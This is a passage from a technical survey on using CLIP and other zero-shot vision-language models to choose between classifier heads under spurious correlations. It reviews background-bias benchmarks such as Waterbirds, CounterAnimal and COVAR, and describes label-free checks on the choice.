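The additive form has some support inside the network. A vision transformer forms its image vector by adding up the outputs of many small components, called attention heads, which are unrelated to classifier heads. Yeo and colleagues computed how much each component contributes to the difference between the two prompts. They model the sum of these contributions as a class part plus a background part that changes sign on mismatched images. To locate the background components, they compared the mismatched images that the model classifies wrongly with those it classifies correctly. Replacing the outputs of these few components with their averages over the dataset raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 62.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 50.3% to 60.5% for ViT-H/14. They left the prompts unchanged, so the wording of "waterbird"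 cannot be the only source of error.

### How web captions create the background weight

Ye and colleagues point out that the captions in CLIP's training data often name only the main object. A picture of a landbird in a forest may be captioned just "a photo of a landbird". If most pictures with that caption show land, training leaves the caption's vector close to those of land backgrounds as well as those of landbirds.

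Training doesn't discourage this, because the background does help to match pictures with texts. Suppose that 90% of waterbird photographs on the web show water and 10% of landbird photographs do. Seeing water then multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by nine, and a model that ignored it would match captions less accurately. If $g$ in the score model is measured in log odds, $b$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A landbird over water is classified correctly only if its shape and plumage favour "landbird" by more than nine to one. A large bird in sharp focus may meet that threshold easily, but a distant silhouette may not.

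In the Waterbirds test set, each class of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds, so the correct weight for the background is zero. The selector has no information about this split and therefore weights the background by how often birds and backgrounds occur together in web images, a correlation the test set was deliberately built to remove.

Ye and colleagues also prove that a model with such a bias predicts the wrong class. Their proof adds little to the informal argument, because they assume that the text is almost perfectly tied to the background and that the correct class has a probability near zero. These assumptions describe the case in which $b$ is much larger than $a$, and only experiments can show how often that case occurs.

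### Classifying the background alone

One way to measure $b$ is to run CLIP on the background without the bird. Wu and Cai separated the two with a segmentation model, which outlines objects, and computed the background's similarity to one class prompt minus its similarity to the other. Across 1,500 randomly sampled images, this difference correlated positively with the same difference for the full picture. They found the same on CelebA for faces with the hair removed.

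This is direct evidence that $b$ is above zero, though a correlation is harder to interpret in the training images. In an evenly split sample, the background is unrelated to the bird, so a correlation has to come from the background itself. But 95% of the training images have a background that matches the bird, so a selector that used only the bird would also produce a positive correlation.

Wu and Cai also ran the reverse test, giving ViT-L/14 images that show only the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 56.5%, so the background explains some of the errors, but the model still misclassifies over 40% of one group without it. The model seems to handle the categories "waterbird" and "landbird" poorly, which fits the earlier results on wording. However, the result depends on what replaces the background. Filling it with noise lowered worst-group accuracy to 33.9% and average accuracy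 to 60.2%, so an artificial background can reduce accuracy more than a misleading one.

### CounterAnimal and a reanalysis of its errors

Waterbirds is an artificial set with two odd class names. CounterAnimal uses natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal from ImageNet, divided into an easy set with common backgrounds and a hard set with rare ones. A polar bear on snow is easy and a polar bear on grass is hard. The model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues report these results for the OpenCLIP models:

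| Model | Hard set | Easy set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 54.8% | 75.9% | 21.1 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.1% | 81.9% | 15.8 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 72.7% | 87.4% | 14.7 points |

(The easy-set column adds the reported gap to the hard-set accuracy.)

For choosing a head, CLIP's accuracy on the hard set matters more than the gaps. If the model classifies an image correctly among 1,000 classes, it would also pick the right class from any pair that includes it. So if one head predicted the animal and the other predicted a class typical of the background, the selector would choose the animal on at least 54.8% of the hard images. Even the smallest model's $q$ would therefore average above 1/2 over these animals, although it may fall below 1/2 for individual classes.

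The gap between the easy and hard sets may not measure reliance on backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that the split is based on CLIP's accuracy and that the two sets differ in other ways, such as the pose of the flamingos. They examined ViT-B/16's errors with their own method, which groups an image's patches into clusters of similar content and stops the network from attending to one cluster at a time. The drop in similarity to the predicted class shows how much that cluster contributed. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions overlapped mainly with the background, according to an automatic outline of the object. They used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to judge whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

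The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy images in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds accounted for 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set. Across both sets, confusion between similar classes accounted for 60.4% of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds.

Background-driven errors make up an equal share of the errors on easy and hard images, but the hard images, which have unusual backgrounds, have more errors overall. Background-driven errors therefore affect 2.0% of the easy images and 3.4% of the hard ones. This 1.4-point increase explains only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rates.

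The method may also miss some of the background's influence. It measures how much a region adds to the similarity with the predicted class, but the selector's choice depends on the difference between the similarities to two classes. Suppose a spotted cat raises the similarity to "jaguar" and "cheetah" equally, and dry grass adds a little to "cheetah" alone. The cat contributes nearly all of the similarity, so the method counts a foreground error, even though the grass caused it. In the score model, $b$ can exceed $a$ even when the object contributes most of both similarities.

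Conversely, a model can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Agarwal and colleagues show a picture of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along fast streams, which ViT-B/16 classifies correctly by relying on the surrounding water.

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR to vary the background and little else. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including vehicles and animals, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen, producing 33,000 images. They then changed the object's scale, viewpoint, orientation or position in each image, bringing the total to 396,000.

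Changing only the backgrounds lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 percentage points, to 52.2%. Accuracy barely changed for three classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others. An average $q$ from one task is therefore little help in estimating $q$ for a particular class on another.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models. The table lists five of them, with each model's accuracy in choosing among 1,000 classes and the share of its errors that the cluster method attributes to the background.

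| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Background share of errors | Accuracy, object also rescaled | Background share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-SO/14 (WebLI) | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

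By the same argument as for CounterAnimal, an accuracy above 50% among 1,000 classes means that the selector would choose the object's class on most of these images, whichever wrong class the other head gave. With new backgrounds alone, 17 of the 18 models exceed 50%, all but OpenAI's ViT-B/32. After rescaling, none does. The selector's $q$ could still be above 1/2 there, since choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, but the accuracies no longer guarantee it.

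The rise in background-driven errors after rescaling fits the score model. A smaller object supplies weaker evidence, so $a$ shrinks, and the background fills more of the picture. Using the rule on photographs of distant animals therefore requires more caution than using it on close-ups.

Newer or larger models do not always depend less on the background. The SigLIP2 model in the table is among the more accurate, but the background accounts for a larger share of its errors than it does for either OpenAI model. Smaller patches seem to reduce this dependence. With the same training data, ViT-B/16 had 14.2% background-driven errors on the new backgrounds, compared with 23.6% for ViT-B/32.

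COVAR's two measurements disagree. If the editing changed only the background, as intended, the background should account for the whole loss of 23.78 points. But for ViT-B/16 the cluster method attributes only 15.6% of the errors to the background, or about 7.5% of the images. Either the editing model also damaged the objects or made the pictures look unnatural, or the cluster method misses cases in which the background changes a close decision. Both may be true. For the same reasons, the reanalysis of CounterAnimal probably gives a lower limit on the background's influence, and the drop in accuracy on COVAR an upper limit.

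All this evidence favours the rule more than the Waterbirds results do. CLIP seems to handle a familiar object in a strange place better than the word "waterbird". But the benchmarks mostly test names like "polar bear" and "airship", which are common in web captions, and the rule would be most useful for specialised tasks whose class names are rare.

### SpuriVerse and multimodal chat models

A multimodal chat model, which answers written questions about a picture, could also serve as the selector by classifying the target images from the class names. Such models capture far more of what words mean than CLIP-type models do, and one might expect their answers about a bird not to depend on the background.

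In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a misleading feature of an image causes a model to answer wrongly. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which GPT-4o had answered 11,225 wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of its own errors as possibly caused by such a feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. In a typical case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model says it is raining.

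To check the cause, Yang and colleagues generated twenty new pictures for each case, ten with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present. For each of these cases, the benchmark contains the original picture and the ten misleading ones, 1,364 questions in all.

The 15 models tested were current in the first half of 2025 or older. On the original pictures, random guessing would score 40.7%, and the best two models reached 37.9%. On the generated misleading pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini did best with 51.5%, and o3 reached 50.0%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. All models scored below 50% on background context, one of six kinds of misleading feature.

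These numbers aren't typical values of $q$, because Yang and colleagues selected cases that a strong model had failed on. The 124 cases are 0.2% of the questions they began with. GPT-4o's 15.3% on the original pictures is low largely because those are its own mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, though the selection favours cases with a large effect there too. The benchmark does show that capable models fail in this way and that different models share these failures, since systems from several other companies also did worse than chance on GPT-4o's errors. Asking a second chat model would therefore add less independent evidence than it seems to.

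GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when Yang and colleagues told it to describe any potentially misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 80.5% to 78.6%.

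## Studies that use a zero-shot model or another stand-in for missing labels

No published study appears to have chosen between the heads of a DivDis, D-BAT or ACE model by their agreement with CLIP. Lee and colleagues' selection procedures all require target labels or someone who knows which object matters. Daniels and colleagues list unsupervised model selection among ACE's advantages, but they use the validation loss to choose training settings, not a head. The nearest evidence comes from studies that use a stand-in for missing labels for other purposes, such as flagging errors, labelling the shortcut, ranking models or deciding when to stop training.

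### Flagging a classifier's errors

Failure detection aims to flag the images that a classifier gets wrong. In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to do this. They ask a language model such as GPT-3 for the visible attributes of each class, which for a cat might be whiskers, pointy ears, paws and slitted eyes. Then they build a second version of the classifier by aligning its image features with those attributes in CLIP's embedding space. They flag an image as a likely failure when the two versions disagree strongly. Setting the cut-off for disagreement requires labels, because they choose it so that the share of validation images not flagged roughly equals the classifier's true accuracy.

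Subramanyam and colleagues tested their detector on spurious correlations, class imbalance, artificial image corruption and changes of visual style. They report higher recall and a higher Matthews correlation coefficient than earlier detectors achieved. The coefficient measures how well the detector's flags match the actual errors (0 for random flags, 1 for perfect ones).

This bears on the premise that the selector is right more often than wrong where the heads disagree. Suppose a zero-shot selector flags every image on which it disagrees with an exact background head. That head errs on all the mismatched images, and the selector disagrees with it on a share $q$ of them, so the detector's recall on failures is exactly $q$. On matched images, where the background head is always right, the selector raises a false alarm on a share $1-m$. The flags correlate positively with the errors whenever

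$$q>1-m.$$

At $m=0.95$, any $q$ above 0.05 gives a positive correlation, while the rule needs a $q$ above 0.5.

The failing selector from the worked example would be a respectable failure detector. It flags 210 of the background head's 500 errors and raises 25 false alarms, so 89% of its flags are correct and its Matthews coefficient is 0.44. Yet with the same predictions, the rule keeps the background head. A good overall score in failure detection is therefore weak evidence that a selector can choose between heads. Recall above 1/2 on the errors of a pure shortcut classifier would be direct evidence that it can.

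The results of *DECIDER* don't give that number for CLIP. Its reference model reuses the classifier's features, so it can have the same weaknesses. A conventionally trained classifier also follows the shortcut only part of the time.

### Labelling the shortcut instead of the class

Group DRO, the training method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs to know the background of every training image. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace most of these human labels with estimates. They train a small classifier to recognise the background from a few labelled images, and use its probabilities as soft group labels. A bird on a wooded shore might count 0.7 towards the water group and 0.3 towards the land group. With $Q_{ig}$ for the probability that image $i$ belongs to group $g$ and $\ell_i$ for its loss, training minimises

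$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

The last term, whose strength $C$ the user sets, gives small groups extra weight to counter overfitting to the large ones.

Few human labels were enough. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.0% with background labels for the whole validation set, about the same as the 90.7% of group DRO with labels for every training and validation image. It was 89.2% with labels for 5% of the validation set, about 60 images. On the hair-colour task, 988 labelled images gave 89.4%, against 88.7% for group DRO with 182,637. Ghosal and Li also describe a version without group-labelled images. A zero-shot model could in principle supply the group labels, using prompts that name the backgrounds.

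Like group DRO, this version can't make up for the lack of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds-CC. If the background classifier gave "land" a probability of 3% for each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, the missing group would have an effective size of about 32, but it would consist entirely of pictures of waterbirds on water. Background labels would be more useful on the unlabelled target images, since the head that agrees with them is the shortcut head, but someone would first have to know that the background is the shortcut.

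According to *Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (2025), an earlier method called CA uses zero-shot class predictions to find minority groups. It compares each image's prediction with the known training label and treats an error as a sign that the image belongs to a minority group.

This use of CLIP works best when the model's errors are concentrated in images with misleading backgrounds, which is almost the opposite of what the rule requires. Suppose 5% of the training images are mismatched. With $m=0.95$ for both selectors, mismatched images would make up 38% of the errors for the failing selector ($q=0.42$) but only 27% for the successful one ($q=0.64$). The selector that picks the wrong head is therefore the better guide to minority groups. If a method of this sort works well with a given CLIP model, that is no reason to trust the same model to choose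 a head, and may even be a reason not to.

### Ranking zero-shot models without labels

Anyone who applies the rule also has to choose a selector, and there are dozens of CLIP-type models. Ding and colleagues try to rank them with only the class names and the unlabelled target images. Their score, VEGA, compares two graphs with one node per class:

- In the text graph, each node is the vector of a class prompt, and each edge is the cosine similarity between two prompts.
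- In the image graph, each node is the set of images that the model assigns to a class, and each edge measures how far apart two of these sets lie, treating each as a normal distribution.

VEGA adds the average similarity between the images and their assigned prompts to the correlation between the two sets of edges. For example, if "wolf" and "dog" lie close together as words, the pictures assigned to them should too.

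Ding and colleagues tested VEGA on models from the CLIP family, on models trained with other methods, and on combinations of a model and a prompt template. One of their measures is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs VEGA orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. They report that VEGA predicts accuracy reliably in all three settings.

The score is much less informative on the two-class tasks that matter here. With two classes, each graph has a single edge, which gives only one pair of values, too few to compute a correlation. The score then measures only how close the images lie to the prompts the model has assigned to them. A model that places every seascape near "waterbird" would score well on this measure, even when some of the seascapes have landbirds in front.

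VEGA is also meant to rank models by average accuracy. The comparison of prompt templates on Waterbirds showed that average accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls, so a correct ranking by average accuracy may not put the selector with the highest $q$ first. VEGA cannot rank the heads themselves either, because they have no text vectors to compare.

### Choosing settings in domain adaptation

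Domain adaptation adjusts a trained model to unlabelled images from a new source, such as moving from product photographs to webcam pictures. Labels are also scarce here when someone has to pick a checkpoint or a training setting, but even the most closely related studies don't make that choice by measuring agreement with CLIP.

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation Guided by Vision and Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2024) uses CLIP to guide the adaptation of another network. It sets the strength of the guidance based on CLIP's accuracy on a few labelled target images, comparing a classifier built from CLIP's text vectors with one built from CLIP's image features. When the image classifier was more accurate, weak guidance generally gave better results.

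The paper cautions that a few labelled images may not represent the target data, and that CLIP's accuracy may not track that of the adapted network. It therefore averages the accuracies over all pairs of domains in a dataset and chooses one strength for the whole dataset. The second caution also applies to the rule, because a selector's overall accuracy does not determine which head it picks.

Yan and Wang (2026), in *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, adapt CLIP itself by training it on its own most confident predictions and adding less certain ones as training goes on. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on the texture dataset DTD rose from 44.4% to 57.7%. They had no labelled validation set, so they fixed the settings in advance, with 50 passes over the data and the same thresholds and loss weights for all six datasets.

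Agreement with the zero-shot predictions would have been a poor way to choose a checkpoint in that study, because it would always select the unadapted model. Before the first training step, the model being adapted is the zero-shot model, so its agreement is 100%. The final model's accuracy on DTD is 13.3 percentage points higher, so its predictions must differ from the zero-shot model's on at least 13.3% of the images. Choosing by agreement can only make sense when the candidates have learned from something other than the zero-shot model, as the heads have from the source labels.

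Yan and Wang also compared training schedules and found small differences, as is usual for such choices. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 gave 58.4% on DTD, 0.7 points better than lowering it from 0.98 to 0.95. The stricter schedule was better by 1.1 points on aircraft models and 0.4 points on pet breeds. By contrast, an exact bird head and an exact background head differ by 50 points on the Waterbirds-CC target data.

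### Validation against a biased classifier

Stand-ins for missing labels don't have to involve language. Many methods are meant to counter shortcuts without group labels, but in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) point out that most still use these labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and do much worse without them. Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. First, a network learns features from the training images without any labels. Then a linear classifier learns to predict the class labels from these fixed features. Because this classifier is simple, it tends to rely on the shortcut, so its predictions can stand in for the background label.

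These predictions serve twice. In training, they correct the loss through what is called logit adjustment. With $z$ for the biased classifier's output and $h(x)_y$ for the score that the new network gives to class $y$, the network learns to fit

$$p(y\mid x,z)\propto\exp\big(h(x)_y+\log \hat p(y\mid z)\big).$$

In the original Waterbirds training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to one. If $z$ identified the background perfectly, the second term would already favour "landbird" on land by $\ln 62\approx 4.1$. The network gains little by learning the background again, so it has to learn from the bird. At test time, the network predicts without the correction term.

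Tsirigotis and colleagues use the same biased predictions to divide the validation images into groups, then use the resulting criterion to choose settings and the stopping point. They report that the whole procedure matches or beats methods that use true group labels for validation.

They also ran tests on photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where every shape and colour appears in training but some pairings do not. This data is closer to a complete correlation than most benchmarks, and only their method consistently improved on ordinary training. However, the method needs some shapes to share a colour. If every colour belongs to one shape, $\hat p(y\mid z)$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The adjusted model then fits every label perfectly whatever the network outputs, so the network learns nothing. The validation groups would also be empty, because no labelled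 image would contradict the biased classifier.

### Validation against inferred groups

*Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) groups the validation images by attributes that it detects in them. If $M_a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the images that contain attribute $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of detected attributes, the criterion for choosing a checkpoint is the plain average

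$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}M_a.$$

An attribute found in twenty images counts as much as one found in a thousand, so failing on an unusual background lowers a classifier's score more than it lowers ordinary accuracy. The method needs class labels for the validation images but no group labels. If bird type and background are perfectly correlated in the validation images, a head that identifies the bird perfectly and a head that identifies the background perfectly would both score 100% for every attribute.

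Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of such a criterion in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. They infer each image's group from how hard it is to learn. They train a classifier for only one to three passes over the data, then divide each class into an easy branch of images it classified correctly and a hard branch of images it got wrong. They then train new output units to predict the class and branch together, and can repeat the process to make a deeper tree.

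The hard branches collect minority images because a briefly trained network mostly learns the shortcut. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images on which the shortcut matches the label, and let the early classifier depart from the shortcut on a share $\varepsilon$ of images. Minority images then make up

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

of its errors. With $\rho=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, that is 72%, although such images are only 5% of the data. On the Waterbirds test set, the hard landbird branch received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch 74.4% of the waterbirds on land.

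Garg and colleagues used the lowest validation accuracy among the branches in place of worst-group accuracy. They used this inferred accuracy to choose the settings (over 50 to 100 trials per dataset), the checkpoint and the depth of the tree. They then measured how well it ranked the checkpoints within a training run, using Spearman's rank correlation with the true worst-group accuracy. The table gives these correlations, along with the inferred and true worst-group accuracies after the first division into branches.

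| Dataset | Shortcut or rare subgroup | Rank correlation | Inferred worst-group accuracy (validation) | True worst-group accuracy (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 0.90 ± 0.08 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patches | 0.71 ± 0.04 | Scored by AUC | Scored by AUC |
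| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | Few images of the digit 8 | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The inferred figure ranks checkpoints well on three of the five datasets, but its value is unreliable. It is 16 points too low on both CelebA and the digits with few eights, and 7 points too high on the coloured digits. This may partly be because it measures something slightly different from true worst-group accuracy, which is the share of a group's images that get the right class. The tree gives every image in a branch that branch's class, so the inferred figure is the share of the branch's images that really belong to that class.

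Garg and colleagues attribute the weak correlation on the last dataset to a weak shortcut. Ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% there, so the early classifier gets many eights right, and the hard branch no longer corresponds to the rare digit. The final classifier reached 93.7%, no better than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the method reached 88.0%, against 63.3% for ordinary training and 76.2% for GEORGE, an older method that clusters a network's features and picks the checkpoint by its performance on the worst cluster.

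These methods are given the class of every validation image and estimate its group, whereas the rule estimates the class of target images for which it is unknown. Estimating the group doesn't help when the correlation in the labelled data is complete, because setting $\rho=1$ in the formula above gives a minority share of zero. The hard branches would then contain only ordinary mistakes on matched images.

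These methods also depend on the assumption that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut. If the Waterbirds labels had been meant to describe the background, the methods would treat the intended concept as the bias. A clearly worded class name can show which concept is intended.

### Ranking checkpoints and choosing between heads

Most of these tests rank models that differ in overall quality. The checkpoints of a training run, for example, range from poorly to well trained, so a stand-in can order them correctly by measuring general progress. Two DivDis heads do not differ in this way, because both fit the source labels and they share features and training time. A stand-in that mostly measures general quality would give them nearly equal scores, and small biases towards the background could then determine which head is chosen.

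A stand-in can also have a high rank correlation and still lead to the wrong choice. If it orders ten models perfectly except that it swaps the best two, Spearman's correlation is 0.99 and Kendall's is 0.96, but the stand-in ranks the second-best model first.

An intended head and a shortcut head differ far more than most checkpoints do, so poor results on ordinary model selection wouldn't be strong evidence against the rule either.

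A direct test would take little computing. For Waterbirds-CC, it means training the heads, classifying 1,199 target images with CLIP and checking the choice of head against the labels. Collecting enough cases is harder, because each task yields only one choice per selector, however many images it contains. Lee and colleagues built five tasks with natural images and complete correlations: Waterbirds-CC and the four versions of CelebA-CC. A rule that chose at random between two heads would get all five right about 3% of the time. Because four of the five tasks use the same collection of faces, even a perfect record would be weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

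## Checking the choice, and other ways to make it

The rule always returns a head, and its scores look much the same whether the choice is right or wrong. The four checks below can reveal warning signs without target labels. They only require running a zero-shot model again or counting its votes differently.

### Whether both cells favour the same head

A selector with a strong class bias favours a different head in each cell, so if the same head wins in both cells, class bias alone cannot explain the result.

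In the score model, with weight $a$ on the bird, $b$ on the background and a constant lean $c$ towards "landbird", the same head wins both cells exactly when $|a-b|>|c|$. Passing the check therefore shows that the lean is smaller than the difference between the two weights, but not which weight is larger. The failing selector is right on 45% of one cell and 30% of the other, so the background head wins both and the selector passes the check. The successful selector, at 70% and 40%, splits the cells even though its choice is correct, so a split is a reason to investigate further but alone doesn't justify switching heads.

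### Whether the choice survives rewording

If the zero-shot predictions agree more with the background head when the prompt is "waterbird", but more with the bird head when the prompt is a list of species, the word "water" is the likely cause. Rewording the prompt can expose this kind of failure, but not an association that comes with the concept itself, such as the one between gulls and the sea.

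*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) offers some evidence from language models on how far consistency can be trusted. It compares the correctness of answers with their stability under ten kinds of change, including paraphrase and reordered options. Answers with low consistency had about 8.2 times the odds of being wrong, but consistent wrong answers also occurred at rates of roughly 3.5% to 9.7% for nine of the ten changes. A choice of head that changes under rewording is therefore suspect, but a stable choice is only somewhat more credible.

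Those figures concern single answers, but the rule pools hundreds of votes, so many votes can change without changing the winner. It's worth recording the $q$-like vote shares for each wording as well as the winning head, because a fall from 64% to 52% is a warning even if the same head wins.

### Whether models with different training data agree

Vision-language models differ enough in how much they rely on shortcuts that comparing them is useful. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models trained on 24 datasets. Their hardest benchmark, UrbanCars, contains composite pictures of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. The prompts name body types such as "sedan" and "pickup", because "urban" and "country" would also describe the background.

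Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The rule would select a head that classifies the car perfectly over one that classifies either shortcut perfectly if the first or second model were the selector, but it might not if the third were.

Training data predicted robustness better than model size did. Models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, though the models averaged also differ in architecture. When they varied only the size of the image network, larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average. Dreyer and colleagues found that larger CLIP models were better at telling true members of a class from misleading images, so size may help with some shortcuts.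 But for this check, two models trained on different data are a better pair than two sizes of the same model.

If the models choose different heads, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement doesn't show which. If they agree, the strength of the evidence depends on how often they make the same errors. Suppose each of three models picks the right head 80% of the time, and both heads are equally plausible beforehand. A unanimous choice has odds of 64 to 1 in its favour if the models err independently, but only 4 to 1, the same as for one model, if they always err together.

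Language models share errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found cases, in a small sample, where GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

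A multimodal chat model may not be an independent check on CLIP either, because many such models use CLIP's frozen image encoder to process images. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy depends on how often concepts occurred together in its training data, and that chat models built on CLIP show the same pattern.

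*AnchorScore* (2026) is a partial counterexample. On eight classes of teacher behaviour, CLIP and multimodal language models did poorly on the same classes, but the study detected no similarity in which pairs of classes they confused. This offers little reassurance when choosing between two classes, because there is only one wrong answer and shared difficulty is enough to produce shared errors.

The natural measure of shared errors is error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) uses to compare models with people. With $o$ for the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $e$ for the share expected if their errors were independent, it is

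$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}.$$

Computing $e$ requires each classifier's accuracy, and therefore labels. Raw agreement can't be used instead, because two independent selectors that pick the bird head on 42% of the disagreement set agree with each other on $0.42^2+0.58^2=51.3\%$ of it, and so do two that pick it on 58%.

### Whether prompts for the shortcut match the other head

In the last check, the same model classifies the target images again with prompts that describe the suspected shortcut, such as "a photo of a land background" and "a photo of a water background". If predictions from the first pair of prompts depend on the bird and those from the second depend on the background, the two sets of predictions should agree most with different heads.

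Suppose the successful selector uses the usual 1,000 target images, half of them mismatched, and the background prompts identify the background on 485 of the 500 matched images and 450 of the 500 mismatched ones. Their predictions then match the background head's on 485 + 450 = 935 images and the bird head's on 485 + 50 = 535.

| Agreement score | Bird head | Background head |
|---|---|---|
| Bird prompts | 0.795 | 0.655 |
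| Background prompts | 0.535 | 0.935 |

Each row has a different winner, as it should. With the failing selector, the top row becomes 0.685 and 0.765, and the background head wins both rows. This is a clear warning, because the selector has chosen the same head for two questions with different meanings.

The table can also repair the choice. Instead of taking each row's winner, one can match each pair of prompts to a different head and keep the matching with the higher total. For the failing selector, the intended matching scores 0.685 + 0.935 = 1.62 and the reverse scores 0.765 + 0.535 = 1.30, so the bird prompts get the bird head after all. If $v$ is the share of the disagreement set on which the background prompts side with the background head, the intended matching leads by

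$$2r(q+v-1).$$

The bird head wins whenever $q+v$ exceeds 1, so at $v=0.9$, a $q$ above 0.1 is enough. Predictions from the bird prompts now only have to agree with the bird head more often than those from the background prompts do, even if they agree with it on fewer than half of the disagreements.

The size of $v$ depends on the shortcut. In Yeo and colleagues' generated pictures of people at work, all three OpenCLIP models identified gender with 99% accuracy, so gender prompts would be very reliable there. Dehdashtian and colleagues found it much harder to predict sex from CLIP's features in a set of 597 face portraits.

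However, someone has to name the shortcut, and they may name the wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues found that many errors blamed on backgrounds had other causes. If the second head follows something unrelated to the background, $v$ is about 1/2, so the second row is nearly tied and the matching rule reduces to the original condition that $q$ exceed 1/2.

### How a wrong choice can pass all four checks

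Suppose every waterbird in the source data is flying and every landbird is perched. One head learns to recognize the kind of bird and the other learns to recognize whether it is flying, but the user suspects that one of them relies on the background. In the target data, the heads disagree on perched waterbirds and flying landbirds.

Photographs on the web often show gulls and terns in flight. Suppose every available selector has learned this association and agrees with the flight head on 60% of the photographs in each cell. The flight head then wins both cells, and it still wins when "seabird" replaces "waterbird" in the prompts or when the selector is a model trained on other web data. The background prompts favour the bird head, since most waterbirds in the target photographs are still near water. If these prompts agree with the bird head on 70% of the disagreements, the two-by-two table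 looks as it would for a correct choice. The user then keeps the flight head and discards the bird head, mistaking the bird head for a background classifier.

The first three checks vary the cell, the wording and the model, so they cannot detect a bias that stays constant across all three. The prompts for the shortcut add new information, but only about the shortcut they name.

### Selectors with a correction for shortcuts

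Researchers have developed several ways to make zero-shot predictions less dependent on shortcuts, and the corrected predictions can serve as the selector.

SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, gives each image the prompt template with the largest gap between its class similarities. It changes only the prompts and needs no information about the shortcut. On CelebA, templates with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy for all five models, but Ye and colleagues did not report this correlation for Waterbirds, where backgrounds cause more trouble.

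SegDebias, by Wu and Cai, changes the image before CLIP classifies it. The user names the region that matters, such as "bird", but doesn't need to know what misleads the model. A detector draws a box around the region and a segmentation model traces its outline. The method then alters the rest of the picture until the background is equally similar to both class prompts, to within 0.001, and puts the original bird back. Naming the region is easy for birds and hair, but the method does not help when the shortcut lies inside the region, such as a gull's flying pose, which remains after the background is altered.

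FairerCLIP, by Dehdashtian and colleagues, changes the vectors. CLIP first guesses both the class and the background of every image from prompts. The method then learns new versions of the image and text vectors, $Z_I$ and $Z_T$, that maximise

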